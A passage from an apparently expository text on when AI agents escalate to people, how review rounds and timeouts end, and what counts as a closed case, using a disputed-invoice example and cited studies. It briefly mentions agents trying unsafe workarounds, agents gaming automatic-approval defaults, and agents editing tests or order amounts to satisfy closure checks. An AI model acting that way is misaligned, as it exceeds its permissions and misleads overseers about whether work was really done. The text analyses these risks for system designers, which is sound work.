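An agent can escalate too early, when a fault is only temporary, or keep trying when the barrier is permanent. To distinguish these mistakes, Chen and colleagues defined in advance what counts as sufficient evidence for each blocker. For a missing package, the agent must have seen the program fail to load it and have tried and failed to install it. For a lost sandbox, it must have seen three failed calls in a row, because the temporary version of the fault clears after two. The point of sufficient evidence is the first step at which the agent's record contains all the required evidence. They note that the three-failure rule is specific to the experiment and is not a general limit on useful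 retries.

Eight models worked on the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. In one version, an agent could end a run only by declaring the task complete, although it could add that it hadn't verified the repair. The other version added a tool that escalated to a person and ended the run, along with instructions on when to use it.

Without the tool, agents found enough evidence in 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. With the tool, the average fell to 17.5 further calls, and the share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%. Agents took just as long to find the evidence with the tool as without it, so the tool changed what they did after finding it. The instructions may explain some of the improvement, because the researchers never tested the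 tool without them.

The models differed widely in runs with a persistent barrier:

| Model | Used up the budget without the tool | Used up the budget with the tool | Escalated when they had the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
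| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% |

A model's ability didn't predict whether it would persist too long. Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired the fewest tasks when there were no obstacles (43.1%), but it hardly ever used up its budget because it usually declared the task complete and marked the repair as unverified. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 67.6% and used up its budget in two out of five runs. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and its results give little basis for predicting how those models would behave.

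Some agents that carried on also tried unsafe workarounds, which became much rarer when they could escalate.

The tool helped much less when the right response was something other than asking for help. When the reported fault was already gone, agents ended the run correctly in 10.7% of cases without the tool and 11.5% with it. When they couldn't read the tests, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. The payment agent would face the first situation if a colleague had already corrected the invoice. An agent trained to complete tasks may change something anyway, even if it has an escalation button.

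### Handing over too early

Giving agents an easy way to hand over could make them give up too soon. This happened in ten runs, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5. The sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls, but the agents escalated without repairing anything.

These ten mistakes occurred in 0.6% of the 1,632 runs in which agents had the tool and met a temporary fault. Under persistent barriers, the tool reduced the share of runs that used up their budget by 27 percentage points. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the tool would do more harm than good only where temporary faults are more than about 45 times as common as persistent ones. That is possible for an agent that depends on an unreliable network.

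The balance is less favourable for Terra. It never used up its budget in the first place, so the tool saved only about nine calls per blocked run, and Terra handed over too early in 4.4% of its runs with a temporary fault. A designer using Terra might require a few spaced retries before the tool becomes available. Such a rule would only delay Haiku, which never handed over too early on the temporary sandbox fault.

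The main experiment has a larger gap because each run ended at the handoff, so it can't show what agents do when a reviewer sends the case back. The idea of sufficient evidence also applies to reviewers, though. One reply of "please check the amount" doesn't prove that the finance reviewer can't help. If the agent then sends both documents, explains the difference in unit price and gets the same reply, it has good evidence that asking this reviewer again won't work. Sending the same request again would be over-persistence, just as it would be with a tool.

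### Reminders and incomplete handoffs

Since Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the escalation tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor, a program that tracks the agent's failures and recovery attempts. When these match a known pattern, the monitor adds a short reminder to review what work remains possible, along with a partly completed request for help. The agent can ignore both. In this experiment, once an escalation was accepted, a script removed the blocker and the agent continued with its remaining steps.

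On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised the share of runs with an accepted escalation from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. It made no clear difference on tasks without a blocker, where the agent succeeded about half the time either way. Assuming that only runs with an accepted escalation could end in a successful repair, about half of those runs did so with or without the monitor. The gain therefore seems to come from the agent asking for help more often rather than from better requests.

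The result covers one model, and more than half of its blocked runs still ended without an accepted escalation. The scripted reviewer was also ideal. It always had the authority to help, interpreted every request correctly and acted immediately, so *c* was 1 in the earlier notation. A team whose reviewers settle half of all requests in the first round should expect a smaller gain, or more rounds.

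The requests were often incomplete. Another AI model rated 74.1% of 3,149 requests from the main experiment sufficient for someone to act on and 25.9% only partly sufficient. Nearly all the requests named the blocker and the help the agent needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress, such as what it had already changed or tested. This gap accounted for almost all of the partial ratings.

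Models that escalated often didn't always write sufficient requests. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82.0% of blocked runs, but only 52.7% of its requests were sufficient, compared with 86.9% for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which seldom escalated. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest, at 92.1%, but it was also the judge. Although the requests it judged didn't show which model had written them, its scores may still have favored its own style. Software could supply much of the missing information from the agent's log, as it could for the "already tried" part of the invoice request.

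### When people take over from an agent

In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle cases that an agent has already got wrong, which a script can't show. They used a field experiment at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, the company randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. Everyone worked as usual for two weeks. For the next 17 days, 302 of them supervised an AI agent that answered standard enquiries and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, about 6% of which were standard enough for the agent.

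The agent handled 11,069 chats. A monitoring program passed a chat to the supervising worker if the enquiry was beyond the agent's abilities or if the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers could also step in before the program did. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish.

| Reason for the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Length of the chat | Customers who returned with the same issue within a week | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
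|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Upset customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 percentage points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No handover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

The lengths differ from the published percentages because the study analysed the logarithm of chat length and reported the coefficients as percentages. For upset customers the coefficient is 0.408, so their chats lasted *e*^0.408, or 1.50, times as long.

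After a technical escalation, workers generally resolved the problem, although it took longer. They did much worse once a customer was upset, and those customers more often came back with the same issue. Each return starts a new chat, so this loop is easy to miss.

Wang and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference. In their account, the program often noticed only late in the chat that a customer was upset, and workers then made less effort, perhaps because the case seemed hopeless. The timing part is convincing, since dividing the published averages suggests that the agent and customer had exchanged about seven rounds of messages before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical one. The evidence for reduced effort is weaker. Workers sent 8.9 messages after taking over in emotional escalations and 10.0 in technical ones, and they showed about as much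 empathy in both.

The comparison is also flawed because the researchers matched upset customers with customers who had similar enquiries but may have been calm. Upset customers would probably give lower ratings whoever served them, so some of the 0.93-point drop reflects who these customers were. The company did assign workers to groups at random, which supports the simpler conclusion that introducing the agent lowered ratings for standard enquiries by 0.41 points on average and had no clear effect on how many customers returned.

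Still, it seems sensible to escalate at the first sign of trouble with a customer, and to let workers step in without waiting for an alarm. Misunderstanding the same question twice is enough reason for an agent to hand over, even if the customer is still polite. Today's agents would probably reach their technical limits less often than this one, which Alibaba developed in May 2024, but customers are unlikely to have become more patient.

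### How often should an agent ask?

Users of Claude Code also step in without being asked. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Of these interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. This suggests that users interrupt Claude for something like persisting too long in roughly one turn in a hundred.

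Experienced users also let Claude work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic concludes that these users had moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary, and it argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the data fit it fairly well. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test, so the same approach may work less well elsewhere. For example, someone watching a payment agent may see a wrong transfer only after the money has gone.

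Relying on users to step in is risky if agents don't ask when they should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks when it had all the facts but only 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing ones. It asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about almost as many gaps as Claude but asked more irrelevant questions.

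The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps an agent finds and the share of its questions that are relevant, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. However, a second question about a gap the person has already filled still counts as relevant, so an agent stuck in a loop could get a good score.

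Asking reviewers too often leads to what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests by reflex. The paper recommends blocking dangerous actions outright, approving low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests recording how often reviewers approve something without opening the evidence, which would show fairly early that they have too much to do.

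The threshold formula can take a reviewer's workload into account. Suppose the agent asks about 40 budget choices a day with a threshold of 75%, and 80 a day with a more cautious threshold of 90%. If each round takes 5 minutes and has a 0.8 chance of settling the question, the higher threshold raises the reviewer's work from 250 to 500 minutes a day, but the reviewer has only 420. Each question now delays others. If that delay adds €10 to the €10 cost of the reviewer's time, and a mistake costs €40, the threshold should fall to 1 − 20/40, or 50%. The agent will then make more mistakes.

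The same delay barely changes the threshold when a mistake would be expensive. If a supplier's bank details have changed and a wrong payment would lose €8,600, the extra €10 lowers the threshold from 99.9% to 99.8%. When the queue is full, the agent should ask fewer questions about which budget to charge, but it should still ask before it sends money to a new account.

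## Limits on rounds and waiting time

An agent can hand over at the right moment and still end up in a loop if nothing ends the exchange that follows. Closure rules set in advance when and how an exchange ends, and the simplest ones rely on counts or time limits. A round limit caps the number of requests and answers, a deadline caps the wait for each answer, and a total budget caps the time or money spent on the whole case. A default determines what happens if nobody replies.

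A company needs both a round limit and a deadline for each answer, because a reviewer can meet every deadline without deciding anything, and an unanswered request never completes a round and so never counts towards the limit. The number of rounds times the time allowed for each answer, plus the time reserved for the fallback, must not exceed the time available. Suppose the agent asks about the €8,600 invoice on Monday morning and payment is due on Friday morning, four working days later. If the reviewer has one day for each answer, three rounds leave Thursday for somebody else to decide. Five rounds could run past the due date even if the reviewer met every deadline.

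### A review loop with built-in limits

Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes a working version of these rules. Airflow is an open-source program that companies use to schedule and run data tasks. An agent produces an output, such as a summary of sales figures, and a reviewer approves it, rejects it or requests changes. Either approval or rejection ends the review. If the reviewer requests changes, the agent uses their comments to produce a new output.

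By default, the reviewer sees at most five outputs. They can request changes to the first four but must approve or reject the fifth. If they request changes to the fifth, the task fails and the agent doesn't run again. A separate, optional time limit covers all rounds together, including the time the agent spends on new outputs.

A reviewer who wants to correct one figure in the fifth and final output must either approve the error or throw away the work. Rejection makes the task fail. If the developer has told Airflow to retry failed tasks, the retry discards the comments and starts again with a new first output. The same happens after the round limit, so a task with two retries could show the reviewer 15 outputs. In recent versions, if the developer has turned on a setting that saves progress, a retry after a timeout applies the earlier comments again and resumes at the first unanswered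 round.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists limits that multiply each other among the common design problems. If an agent may ask three times, the messaging software may send each request three times, and the scheduler may run the task three times, one question could reach the reviewer 27 times while every part of the software stayed within its own limit. The study also mentions software that skips the step counter when it continues a run, so the run never reaches its limit. Keeping one counter for the whole case, outside any single run, avoids both problems.

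### When the reviewer doesn't answer

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, warns that agents can stall indefinitely if an approval process has no timeout. Under its three tiers, the agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps an operator informed about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. If the main reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the software falls back on a safe default. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds escalation to management as an option and notes that the safe default is typically to block the action.

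A second reviewer helps when the first is on holiday or ill. It helps less if the first reviewer didn't answer because the request made no sense, since the second will receive the same request. The software must also be able to wait as long as the deadline allows. On AWS's service for running agents, a session ends after 15 minutes if waiting for a reviewer blocks its health check. A company that gives its reviewers a day to answer could lose the session long before the deadline.

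OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends capping the agent's retries or actions and handing over to a person when the agent exceeds the cap, for example after it has repeatedly failed to understand a customer. It also recommends sending high-risk actions, such as large refunds, to a person regardless of the cap until the agent has proved reliable. The cap limits attempts before a handover but not the rounds after it. If the person replies "please check the amount", the agent may start a new set of attempts, so the rounds with the reviewer need a separate count.

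### Hop counts in computer networks

Computer networks solved a similar problem decades ago. Data crosses the internet in small packets passed between routers, and two routers with faulty settings could send a packet back and forth forever. Each packet therefore carries a number between 0 and 255, which every router lowers by at least one. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)*, which reproduces the rules for routers, explains that a router must discard the packet at zero and, in most cases, notify the sender. *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017) keeps this mechanism for the newer version of the internet protocol and adds that a packet's destination should accept it even if the count has reached zero. Similarly, somebody who can decide a case should do so even if it reaches them in the last permitted round.

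The original number was also meant to measure seconds. Router makers found this difficult and mostly counted hops, and the timing was reluctantly made optional. The two purposes also conflicted, because some network tools work properly only if the number is a pure hop count. This is a good reason to keep separate limits for rounds and time.

E-mail servers also detect loops by counting. Each server adds a "Received" line to a message, and refuses the message if it already has too many. Klensin (2008), in *RFC 5321*, the standard for sending e-mail, calls this method "effective, although rarely optimal" and recommends a limit of at least 100. Software often has a lower default, such as 20 in the product described in SparkPost's *mail loop* and 50 in Postfix, a widely used mail server. Dukhovni (2023), in *suspected mail loop*, discusses a genuine message from IBM that had passed through 29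 servers, which is within Postfix's limit but would be blocked by a limit of 20. Networks can use high limits because passing a message to another server takes very little time, whereas a hundred rounds with a reviewer, at five minutes each, would take more than eight hours.

A router can drop a packet because the sender usually has a copy and can send it again. The supplier can't take back the 40 units and deliver them again, and the company owes the money even if its software has closed the case. E-mail is a closer comparison. Klensin says that a server that accepts a message takes responsibility for delivering it or reporting the failure, and that dropping mail silently is dangerous. Microsoft's *Setting the Message Hop Count* describes a server that returns a message to its sender with a report when the hop count exceeds the limit. When a case reaches its limit, somebody has to at least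 receive it and learn why it stopped.

The e-mail standard also prevents failure reports from causing loops. Each report carries an empty return address, and a server must not send a failure report to an empty address. An agent's "limit reached" message needs similar protection. If it opens an ordinary support ticket, another agent may pick up the ticket and send it back.

### How many rounds to allow

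If each round settles 60% of the open cases, the share left after *n* rounds is 0.4ⁿ, or 6.4% after three rounds and about 1% after five. But the cases left over tend to be harder. If the reviewer lacks the authority or knowledge to settle 25 of every 100 cases, and has an 80% chance of settling each of the others in any round, the first round still settles 60 cases, but the second settles only 12 of the remaining 40, and the third about 2 of the remaining 28. The table shows both scenarios for a reviewer with 40 new cases a day, or 800 in a month of 20 working days.

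| Round limit | Open at the limit if every round settles 60% | Open at the limit if the reviewer can't settle a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% (320 cases) | 40% (320 cases) |
| 2 | 16% (128 cases) | 28% (224 cases) |
| 3 | 6.4% (51 cases) | 25.6% (205 cases) |
| 4 | 2.6% (20 cases) | 25.1% (201 cases) |
| 5 | 1.0% (8 cases) | 25.0% (200 cases) |

A manager who measured only the first round would see no difference between these two situations, but by the third round one has four times as many open cases as the other.

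The best limit also depends on two costs. Another round is worthwhile if

chance that it settles the case × cost of cutting off a case it would have settled > cost of the round.

Suppose a round costs €10 of the reviewer's time, and each case that is cut off costs €40 of a manager's time. Another round then needs at least a 25% chance of success to be worthwhile. In the second situation, the first four rounds have chances of 60%, 30%, 8.6% and 1.9%, so the company should allow two. If cutting off a solvable case costs €200, the required chance falls to 5% and the limit rises to three. If it costs €1,000, perhaps because the supplier would stop delivering, the required chance falls to 1% and the limit rises to four.

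If every round settled 60% of the open cases, this calculation would never justify stopping, because the tenth round would be as likely to settle a case as the first. A fixed limit makes sense only if the chance of success falls in later rounds, so a company should measure that chance for each round.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same trade-off to language models that ask users to clarify an ambiguous request. A dialogue earns one point if the model finds the right meaning, with deductions for the model's words and for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking questions until the limit forces it to answer. The scoring deducts nothing for the user's words, though in a finance department the reviewer's time would be the main cost.

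There is good evidence that later rounds tend to achieve less. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 64 software and research tasks with incomplete instructions. After each failed submission, a simulated user described one visible problem, such as a customer being charged twice. The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next submission and another 15% in the one after that. The second attempt therefore fixed only 27% of the remaining problems, leaving 40% of the original total unfixed.

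The models could fix most of these stubborn problems, since they met 84% of the same requirements when they had complete instructions from the start. Liu and colleagues found that the user's reports described a symptom, which agents often repaired without finding the rule behind it. A clearer answer would probably have helped more than another round.

Older research shows how a designer can turn such measurements into a limit. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured what share of the unsolved programming problems each new attempt solved. A GPT-4 model gained almost nothing by the third attempt, while a small Qwen model still made progress at the fifth, so the researchers set the limit at five. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, assume that effectiveness falls in proportion to *e*^(−*λt*) after *t* attempts. The number of attempts before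 it has fallen by *θ*% is then

ln(100 / (100 − *θ*)) / *λ*, rounded up.

For an 80% fall, this gives two attempts for GPT-3.5 Turbo (*λ* = 1.33) and four for Qwen2.5-Coder (*λ* = 0.46). The method is more useful than these numbers, because the models are far weaker than those of late 2026 and were responding to failed tests rather than to a reviewer's comments.

A limit based on past successes will still cut off some tasks that would have succeeded. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) found that OpenHands, a coding agent, finished 80% of its successful tasks within 25 steps, while 80% of its failures ended within 54. A 25-step limit would avoid a lot of wasted work but would lose one success in five.

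Extra rounds can also spoil good work. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), a third round mainly improved research reports that still scored badly after the second, and often lowered the scores of better ones. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one. Even so, a reviewer should be able to accept an adequate result at any point without using all the permitted rounds.

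### What happens at the limit

A limit only ends the exchange, so the company must also decide what happens to the case.

| Outcome | For the disputed invoice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agent pays nothing and tells the supplier why | The company still owes money for 40 units |
| Safe partial result | The agent pays €8,000 and disputes the other €600 | The company must have authorised this beforehand |
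| More senior reviewer | The accounts payable manager takes the case | The manager may have too little time |
| Live conversation | The reviewer phones the buyer | Both must be available, and one must record the result |
| Automatic approval | The agent pays €8,600 | Nobody has decided that the price is right |

Refusal works well when the agent has asked for something new, such as access to the buyer's mailbox, because it leaves everything as it was. It works badly for a debt, which is still owed afterward. If the case can be divided, a partial result is usually better, but the next person must know what the agent has already done. In a simulated phone support case from *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the customer had made all four necessary changes to their settings when the agent reached its limit on errors, and only the final speed test remained. Recording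 the case as "four changes made, speed test outstanding" would let the next person finish in a few minutes, whereas "failed" could lead them to start again.

A manager may have the authority that the first reviewer lacked. If each case takes the manager 15 minutes, the 51 cases left after three rounds in the first situation take about 13 hours a month, and the 205 cases in the second take 51 hours. The manager could also send a case back down, which would restart the loop. E-mail prevents similar loops by ranking the servers that can receive mail for an address. Each server may pass a message only to one that ranks above it, and if there is none, it returns the message as undeliverable. A company could likewise allow cases that have reached their limit to move only upwards.

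In the second situation, if the reviewer and the buyer can reach each other, a call after the second written round makes more sense than a third round. The third round settles 8.6% of the open cases, so at five minutes a round, settling one more case takes about 58 minutes of review. A ten-minute call takes 20 minutes of working time across the two people, and the buyer knows whether anyone agreed to the new price.

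The company can also give the task to a fresh run of the agent. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents over many rounds and checked whether they could have solved the failed rounds from a clean start. They could have solved 15.0% of first-round failures, 55.6% of third-round failures and more than 80% of failures after round 12. Leftover work from earlier rounds seems to have been part of the problem. A new run should therefore receive the decisions made so far but not the whole muddled history, and it must continue the existing count of rounds.

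### When silence can count as an answer

Automatic approval clears the queue and gives reviewers a strong reason to reply on time, but it also rewards an agent for repeating itself. An agent can get a payment approved by sending the same vague request three times, when finding the missing fact might have led the reviewer to refuse it. An agent trained to complete as many payments as possible could learn to ask questions that reviewers can't answer.

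Slow reviewers benefit too, because they can clear their queue by ignoring it and never have to take responsibility for a decision. The busier they are, the more deadlines they miss and the more payments go out unchecked. Someone submitting false invoices would only need to send them at the end of the month, when reviewers are busiest. With a limit of three rounds, the company would make between 51 and 205 unapproved payments a month, in the cases the reviewer had found hardest to settle.

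Automatic refusal has a similar weakness. A reviewer who would rather say no can wait, and the supplier bears the consequences. Some software projects already work this way. Peralta and colleagues list inactivity among the workflow reasons for closing agents' pull requests, and those reasons together accounted for 31.2% of the rejections they examined. Whichever default a company chooses, it should record that the reviewer didn't answer, so that nobody mistakes the default for the reviewer's decision.

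An agent may go ahead with a default action when the reviewer doesn't reply if the action is easy to reverse, little is at stake, and the reviewer knows beforehand what will happen. For example, the agent could choose which department's budget to charge if a mistake costs €40 to correct. It could write, "If I hear nothing by five tomorrow, I will charge this to marketing." The company should check that the reviewer received the message, because silence from someone who is on holiday and hasn't seen it isn't agreement. It should also track the total cost of corrections. If the agent uses the default 200 times a month and is wrong in a tenth of those cases, the corrections cost €800 a month.

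If the supplier's bank details have changed, the agent should not release the money without a reviewer's approval, however long it has to wait. In the price dispute, the agent could pay €8,000 and hold back €600, because the company owes the €8,000 under either price. Doing nothing isn't always the safest default, because the supplier may charge interest or stop delivering if the whole payment is blocked.

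Airflow also lets developers set a default for a single decision. In an example from Apache Airflow's *HITLOperator (Human-in-the-loop)*, the software selects "Reject" if nobody answers within five minutes. Airflow's local test mode doesn't enforce these timeouts. A test request waits until somebody answers, so a developer who tests only in that mode won't see the default applied.

### Useful rounds, rushed decisions and restarted clocks

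A low limit can cut off useful rounds. Early returns often added information in the Vista fault reports, and a case with three real problems may need several rounds. The number of rounds is also a poor measure of progress. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compared AI agents that handled customer complaints and noted that more turns didn't necessarily bring a complaint closer to a resolution.

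One remedy is to count only unproductive rounds, which requires a way to recognise them. Youngman (2007), in *More intelligent mail loop detection*, suggested something similar for e-mail. His servers were rejecting messages that had been caught in a loop elsewhere but had since escaped it. He asked whether a server could check if it had seen a message before, and accept it the first time it arrived, however many lines it carried. For the invoice, the company could stop after two unproductive rounds. It would still need a higher limit on all rounds, perhaps eight, because an agent can add a trivial fact each time and make every round look productive.

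Limits can also lead to hasty decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) cites evidence that people review less well under time pressure. A reviewer who has ten minutes left may approve the invoice just to meet the deadline. The company can reduce the pressure by warning reviewers before the last round and letting them pass the case on without a penalty. It should also let them make small corrections themselves, as Airflow does in its separate tool for one-off approvals. A longer deadline doesn't help when the queue is already full, because the reviewer will still open the request at the last minute.

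People and software can also get around a limit by starting a new case, sometimes unintentionally, as with Airflow's retries. To prevent this, the company can count rounds by invoice instead of by case. A supplier may send a corrected invoice with a new number, so the software should also compare the order number and carry over the earlier rounds. A wrong match would leave a new dispute with too few rounds, so the reviewer should be able to separate the two disputes.

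Pausing the clock, as the IT analysts did, is just as easy, so the company should time the case from the first request until someone settles it. Reviewers may reasonably object that this blames them for days spent waiting for the supplier. The software can separately record who held the case and for how long, and the company can use that record to judge people's work. Only the total time should trigger the fallback, because the payment is due on Friday whoever caused the delay.

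## Final decisions and conditions for closing a case

A round limit can stop the agent from asking about the disputed invoice, but it leaves open whether the company should pay €8,600 or €8,000. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for checking what agents have done, includes the rule "Stopping grants no completion authority". An agent may report that a task is complete only if there is evidence for every goal, no obligation is still open and no action still under way could undo the result.

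Besides a limit, the company needs a short list of decisions that end a request, and needs to tell the agent what each decision allows it to do.

### Six ways to end a request

| Terminal state | In the invoice case | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The owner writes "Pay €8,600." | Pay that amount once, to the account named in the request |
| Approved with limits | The owner writes "Pay €215 for each unit the warehouse confirms, up to €8,600." | Act within the limits without asking again |
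| Refused | The owner writes "Don't pay this invoice. The price is wrong." | Ask the supplier for a corrected invoice, but not ask to pay this one again without new evidence |
| Transferred and accepted | The purchasing manager agrees to decide the price | Answer the manager's questions and stop asking finance |
| Withdrawn | The supplier cancels the invoice and sends one for €8,000 | Pay the new invoice in the usual way and record why the question no longer matters |
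| Expired | Nobody has decided by the deadline | Take only the fallback action that the company authorised beforehand, and report that nobody decided |

"Please check the amount" isn't in the table because it leaves the decision open. A transfer ends the request to finance, but the case stays open with purchasing and the count of rounds does not reset.

Software standards for agents have similar lists. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, has five terminal states: completed, failed, cancelled, rejected and timed out. A task that is waiting for approval or that an agent has partly delegated to another agent isn't finished. These states describe the agent's work, not a reviewer's decision. "Rejected" means that the agent declined the task, so using the same word for a reviewer's refusal could cause confusion.

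Macedo proposes that the loops programmers design for coding agents end in a named state: success, no-op (nothing needed doing), blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error or a spent budget never counts as success. In one example, an agent writes tests until they cover all of a program's code. The loop ends as a success at full coverage, as stalled after two rounds without progress, and as exhausted at its maximum number of turns.

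Macedo classified 50 published loops by hand and found that 74% had named terminal states. This shows that the practice is common in one public catalogue, but not that it works. The paper makes no empirical claim of its own, and Macedo never ran the loops to compare them. Naming these states still seems sensible, because an agent that can report only "finished" cannot report that it gave up. But "blocked", "stalled" and "exhausted" explain why an agent stopped without recording what anyone decided. For the invoice, all three should send the case to its owner.

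### When a closed case is still a problem

Suppose the owner approves an €8,600 payment, the agent sends it, and the software marks the case closed. The next day the bank returns the money because the supplier has closed the account it was sent to. The request ended with a proper decision, but the supplier still hasn't been paid.

Under one healthcare definition, a referral is closed when the patient has completed the specialist appointment and the results are available to the referring doctor. Patel, Schettini and colleagues (2018) used this definition in *Closing the Referral Loop* to analyse referrals from a large US health system's primary care network to 20 busy specialties over the year ending in June 2016.

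| What the records show | Scheduling attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No appointment date | about 40,350 | 38.9% |
| A date, but no documented completed appointment | about 27,310 | 26.3% |
| A documented completed appointment | 36,072 | 34.8% |
| Total | 103,737 | 100% |

The middle row is the remainder, assuming every completed appointment had a date. An appointment that took place but never reached the records counts as incomplete, so the 34.8% doesn't mean that two thirds of patients never saw a specialist. If half of the attempts without a date had led to an unrecorded appointment, the true share would be about 54%. The study also counted scheduling attempts rather than patients, so a patient who needed two attempts may appear once as a failure and once as a success.

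However, a completed appointment meets only half of the definition of a closed loop. *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes* cites studies in which specialists gave the referring doctor no feedback in 15% to 45% of referrals. If the same was true of the documented appointments in Patel and colleagues' data, only 19% to 30% of attempts closed the loop completely. Although the 34.8% is a good measure of what the health system could document, it doesn't reliably show how many patients got the help they needed.

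Later figures are higher. *Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* examined 247,187 referrals using 2022 data and found that 69.2% led to a scheduled appointment and 54.1% to a completed one. It counted referrals instead of scheduling attempts, which may explain part of the difference. The Regenstrief Institute's *Closing the referral loop* (2024) estimates that between a third and a half of US referral loops never close.

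*Closing the Loop* (2017), a joint report by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement and the National Patient Safety Foundation, sets out an expert panel's nine-step process for fully closing a referral. The appointment is the fifth step. Afterwards, the specialist explains the plan to the patient and sends it to the referring doctor, who acknowledges it and goes over it with the patient. The panel recommends keeping the order open until the insurer authorises the visit and someone then schedules or cancels the appointment. The appointment should stay open until the referring doctor receives the plan. These recommendations are expert consensus, and the panel didn't test whether the whole process helps patients.

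Even an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the recipient has read the message. The panel lists the case of a doctor who acknowledges the specialist's note without reading it. A finance reviewer can do the same with a message that a payment has failed.

Scoring people on closure also causes problems. One US quality measure counts the share of referrals for which the referring doctor receives a report from the specialist. The American College of Physicians' review *Closing the Referral Loop* (2018) doesn't support the measure because it might encourage unnecessary care. On an issue tracker run by ONC, the US agency for health IT, one practice complained that it lost points when the specialist never sent the documents or the patient never went. It wanted a way to close these referrals without a report. Counting them all as successes would hide real failures, but a patient who decides not to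 go has ended the referral. Recording it as "withdrawn" would be accurate and wouldn't unfairly improve the practice's score.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents. An exchange can end in several ways, but it counts as fulfilled only if the people concerned accept the evidence of the outcome and every obligation has been met or validly transferred. It can't count as fulfilled if an essential fact is unknown or in dispute. The paper offers a testing method with constructed examples, so it doesn't show that the distinction improves results. But the company can apply it easily by recording the decision and the outcome separately, so that the invoice is "approved" on Thursday and "solved" only when the bank confirms that the supplier has the money.

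### Exit conditions before the first round

The company should write the conditions for closing a case before the agent sends its first request. If it decides what counts as finished only after a week of argument, each department will favour a definition that gets the case off its own list. Users of Macedo's tool for designing loops likewise specify the goal, the check and the stop states before the tool writes anything.

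For the invoice, the conditions could be: "Close the case when the bank confirms a payment that matches the owner's decision, or when the supplier cancels the invoice. If neither has happened by Thursday noon, the accounts payable manager takes the case." The finance reviewer then knows from the start that a vague answer won't close the case.

Some cases can be closed without a round of review. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) describes actions that nobody in an organisation may authorise, such as an insurer issuing a policy in a class it hasn't filed with the regulator. Escalation can't help because no reviewer can approve them. If the law forbids payments to a supplier, the agent should record a refusal and tell finance why, without asking for approval.

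An agent can meet a written condition without solving the problem. If the case closes when the invoice and the order show the same amount, an agent with access to the order could change €8,000 to €8,600. Macedo describes coding agents that edit a test instead of fixing the program. The condition should therefore depend on something the agent can't change, such as the bank's confirmation. The example ends by sending any other case to a manager because nobody can foresee every outcome.

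### Keeping responsibility until someone accepts

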